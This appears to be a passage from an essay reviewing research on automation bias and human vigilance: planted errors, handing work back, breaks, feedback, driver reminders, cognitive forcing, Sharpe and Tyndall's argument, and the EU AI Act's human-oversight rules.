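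The training did nothing to protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead of missing faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch more closely when the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust only the function they saw fail, so trainers have to demonstrate every important kind of failure. This is feasible for an alarm system, but much harder for an AI agent, whose mistakes can take almost any form.

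In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey showed that experiencing a wrong diagnosis protects people against accepting later ones. They gave 88 students an automated aid that diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before making a mistake. For half of the students, it had also made a mistake at the start. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early mistake accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early mistake looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this difference lasted for the whole two hours.

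These results qualify the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conclusion looks right about instructions, since four in five students who received only a warning missed the first silent fault. Showing people the automation's failures reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

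None of these experiments retested people months later, so they do not show how often people would need retraining. Seeing the aid fail during training can also make people check too much. Trainees who saw it miss two faults in ten later opened about a third more readings per minute than other trainees while nothing was wrong. If the real aid misses one fault in 10,000, much of that extra checking may be wasted.

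### Planting errors in live work

Some employers continue to show people errors on the job. Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the fake weapon.

Planted errors should help because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

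Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit of planting errors. Suppose one item in 1,000 contains a real error, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.56 uses the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes. The reviewer will catch about 8% of the real errors. If the employer plants enough errors to raise the rate to one item in 50, and the reviewer adjusts to the new rate, they will catch about 41%. This requires about 20 planted errors in every 1,000 items, and the reviewer will raise two or three false alarms where before there were almost none.

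The calculation assumes that people cannot tell planted errors from real ones. A screener who learns to recognise the slightly artificial look of inserted knives may get very good at finding them but no better at finding real ones. In other work, the employer also has to make sure that planted errors are always removed. An X-ray machine can delete a fictional weapon from the screen, but a bug planted in a program will do real damage if the reviewer approves it and nobody takes it out.

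Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing people who oversee AI agents with planted errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that any monitoring of reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who know that their pay depends on catching canaries will look for canaries, and may overlook other kinds of error.

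### Handing the work back

A designer can try to keep a supervisor alert by handing the work back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the flight simulation used in the complacency experiments. After about 40 minutes in which an automated monitor watched the engine gauges, some participants had to watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had the automated monitor throughout.

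Most later work has gone into more sophisticated schedules than that simple one. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, distinguish three kinds of automation by who or what changes its level. Static automation keeps the division of work fixed unless the pilot switches a mode on or off. Adaptable automation lets the pilot adjust how much the machine does. Adaptive automation adjusts itself, for example by taking over work when the pilot is overloaded and returning it when the pilot has too little to do.

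An adaptive system needs a measure of how engaged the person is. NASA researchers and their university partners used the EEG engagement index, the ratio of fast to slow brain waves. In three studies published in 1999 and 2000, people steered more accurately when the index determined whether they or the autopilot steered.

However, people who steer better may not supervise better. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, participants also managed fuel and had to catch the failures of an automated monitor. The comparison group received the same switches regardless of their own brain activity, which separates the benefit of timing the switches well from the benefit of switching at all.

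People whose own brain activity controlled the switching caught 87% of the monitor's failures, compared with 77% for the others. With 18 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of roughly 8 percentage points to a gain of roughly 27, so the experiment is largely inconclusive. The system seemed to help people who scored high on the complacency questionnaire remember what the other instruments showed, but only about nine such people used it.

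The switches also affected the steering, but the failures people had to catch were in the engine gauges. In the 1996 experiment, people got back the task they had stopped watching closely, which may be why such a crude schedule worked.

Letting people choose when to use the automation was no better, and it gave them another task. In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues gave participants a button that automated the steering for ten seconds. These participants managed the fuel less well than people who received the same switches to automation without having to ask for them, and they rated their workload higher, at 73 out of 100 compared with 61.

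Every handover also creates a risk that the person will think the machine is in control when it isn't. Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals about when and why control is changing hands. The automatic periods in the brain-wave experiment lasted only about ten seconds on average, so a pilot would need these signals very often.

### Shorter watches

Breaks are the best-established remedy for declining vigilance, and they fully restored detection in Mackworth's experiments. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that people who oversee AI agents take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and split long jobs into shifts.

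The main drawback of short watches is that they require more staff. A post that needs someone at all times takes two people if each alternates half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work. Frequent changes also mean the person on watch has often just arrived. Someone who needs 15 minutes to get a feel for the process, like some of Bainbridge's plant operators, will spend half of a 30-minute watch catching up, unless they can follow the process during their other work.

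Rotating supervisors doesn't change how much they trust the machine either. A supervisor who believes the machine never fails has no more reason to check it when rested than when tired.

### Accountability and feedback

If people ease off because checking seems pointless, an employer can try to give them a reason to check by holding them accountable. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would be accountable for their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than the others.

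Imposing accountability on professional pilots, however, did not reduce their errors in an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters had not created that feeling, and careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Professionals who already feel responsible for their passengers probably gain little from a further reminder.

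Another way to motivate people, or at least inform them, is to tell them how well they are doing. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested this in three experiments without automation, reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Students watched zeros, Ds and backward Ds flash on a screen for a twenty-fifth of a second each, and pressed a key only for a zero. Every minute and a half they had a ten-second pause, when some saw their accuracy for the period just ended and others saw only a countdown.

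In the first experiment, which had 595 students and lasted nine minutes, sensitivity fell by 0.17 per period without feedback and by only 0.03 with it. Part of the difference arose because students improved after seeing their first score. From the second period onwards, both groups declined, but about half as much with feedback. A second experiment, which had 99 students and lasted twice as long, also found a smaller decline with feedback.

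In the third experiment, with 281 students at another university, feedback had no benefit. These students scored much higher on tests of reasoning. When Robison and colleagues combined the data from the first and third experiments, they found that feedback helped people with low reasoning scores most and people with high scores hardly at all. They had not planned this analysis, and other differences between the universities could have contributed to the result.

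Both groups had the same pauses, so a theory that vigilance declines because people run out of some mental resource does not easily explain why a score on the screen should slow the decline. Robison and colleagues also doubt that feedback works by motivating people, because it did not change how motivated students said they were. But in the first two experiments they asked about motivation only before the task, and in the third, where they asked during and after it, feedback did not slow the decline. They prefer the idea that people do not notice their own performance slipping, and that a score alerts them to it.

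Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the right answers are known in advance. At work, nobody can tell reviewers about misses that haven't been found, so feedback depends on planted errors or on a second, better check of some of the work. The benefit may also be inconsistent. Robison and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which feedback improved detection and four in which it did not.

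### Reminders for drivers

Cars with partial automation remind drivers to pay attention. Some detect whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes.

Force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. In IIHS's month-long trial of Tesla's Autopilot, about half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Attentive drivers therefore received reminders they did not need, and inattentive drivers could stop the reminders by nudging the wheel. This may help explain why drivers in the trial let fewer reminders escalate as the month went on.

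Drivers who look away from the road can't fool a camera as easily, but even drivers who watch the road may not react. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for half an hour. Then the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag that the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explained the system's limits to some of them. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it.

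Those drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A reminder to look cannot correct that expectation, just as moving the gauges into people's line of sight did not prevent complacency in the 1990s experiments. Reminders are still useful, because a driver looking at a phone will not see the obstacle. About three quarters of the drivers on the test track avoided it.

Mistaken reminders, like other false alarms, may lead drivers to ignore them or stop using the automation.

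### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think about a decision before they can accept a machine's answer. It suits people such as programmers and doctors, who have to accept or reject advice and need something other than a reminder to look. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. One version asked people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

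People who used these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. However, they still accepted some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need it least.

Later studies suggest that judging first can make people less willing to accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing a failing AI's advice did not reject bad advice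 more often than the other physicians.

A reviewer who becomes equally sceptical of good and bad advice will become more accurate only if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose that judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion leads a doctor to reject 10% more of the suggestions, right or wrong, and that the doctor's own answer in those cases is right 80% of the time. The doctor will become less accurate on average if the AI is right 95% of the time, but more accurate if it is right only 60% of the time.

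Judging first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. It gives people practice at the task, which could slow the loss of skill, and it leaves a record of their disagreements with the AI, which could reveal a breakdown. But people have to do the whole job themselves before they see the machine's answer, which cancels much of the work the machine was meant to save. It would make no sense to write a program of several thousand lines before looking at the AI's version.

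### Sharpe and Tyndall's argument

All these remedies reduce lapses, and none removes them. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that no remedy ever could, because perfect vigilance is impossible for human beings. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Attention rises and falls several times a second with rhythms in the brain, and over longer periods with the activity of brain networks, chemical signals and the need for sleep.
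2. These changes are part of how a healthy brain works, so training, motivation and willpower cannot abolish them.
3. Any job that requires uninterrupted attention therefore requires something nobody can do.
4. Designers should build systems that remain safe when attention lapses.

Sharpe and Tyndall consider several apparent exceptions to the usual limits on attention, including elite soldiers, Buddhist monks, people absorbed in a demanding activity and people taking the stimulant modafinil. All of them can stay attentive for much longer than usual, but Sharpe and Tyndall argue that close study finds lapses even in these people. In their view, these people manage their attention better but still have the same limits.

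Few jobs need perfect vigilance, which limits what the argument from the brain's rhythms shows. A dip in attention lasting a tenth of a second does not matter if a warning light stays on for a minute, and a supervisor who catches 99% of failures may be adequate. Experiments on a particular job can show whether people can be vigilant enough for it, but the brain's rhythms cannot. The experiments on feedback, money and rest show that much of the ordinary decline in detection can be prevented or reversed.

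Some of the practical evidence is weak too. Sharpe and Tyndall report that operators can control an industrial process directly for up to 45 minutes before they need more help from technology, but that lifeguards' detection drops significantly within ten minutes, so no general time limit fits both. They cite two sources on how often to rotate surveillance staff, one of which is a law article about human rights and AI at African borders.

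*Designing for human attention*, a shorter article for practitioners by Sharpe and Tyndall, begins with a train driver in New York who failed to slow down for a curve, killing four people. Sharpe and Tyndall attribute the derailment to a momentary lapse of attention that was inevitable given enough time on the task. The details match a derailment in the Bronx in December 2013, although Sharpe and Tyndall date it to February. The NTSB concluded that the driver had fallen asleep because of undiagnosed sleep apnoea, a disorder that medical screening can detect.

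The derailment supports their practical advice better than their theory. An automatic system that enforced the speed limit would have stopped the train whether the driver was asleep, daydreaming or looking at a phone. A program that compared the Royal Majesty's two receivers could have raised the alarm long before the ship reached the shoals, however closely the officers were watching. Such safeguards do not depend on anyone's attention, so designers can recommend them without knowing why attention fails.

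Systems that support people's attention also add another machine that can fail. Sharpe and Tyndall suggest that a drowning-detection system could watch a pool continuously while lifeguards judge whether a motionless swimmer is drowning or holding their breath. If the detector misses a swimmer, a lifeguard who has got used to waiting for its alerts may miss them too. Sharpe and Tyndall warn that supporting people's attention can lead to over-reliance, and that taking people out of monitoring altogether would leave nobody to catch the machine's failures.

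The harm from disengagement depends on how often the person and the machine miss the same emergencies. Suppose a lifeguard working alone misses 10% of emergencies and a detector misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both will miss one emergency in 200. If the lifeguard relaxes and misses half of the emergencies that the detector misses, both will miss one in 40. That is five times as many, but still a quarter of what the lifeguard would miss alone. An employer can therefore accept some complacency in exchange for a good detector, provided it tests the lifeguard and detector together instead of assuming their misses are independent.

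### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human attention more than Sharpe and Tyndall would. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

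As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act required most high-risk systems to comply by 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these deadlines to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Awareness of the problem is a weak safeguard by itself. Most of the students who received only a warning that their aid could fail still missed its first silent fault. A maker who meets this part of Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual will probably achieve very little. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it.

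However, the article also allows stronger measures. It requires oversight to be effective, and a maker could try to achieve this with demonstrated failures, planted errors or an interface that shows the evidence against a recommendation. The Act does not rely on overseers alone, because other articles require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. On a generous reading, it is compatible with Sharpe and Tyndall's advice. But a regulator has to run an experiment to find out whether overseers catch errors, whereas it can easily check whether a manual mentions automation bias.

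Article 14 sets a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. How well this works depends largely on how employers interpret "separately". Cymek's inspectors kept up their effort when they could not see each other's findings. If the second person sees the first one's approval, the second check may add little.
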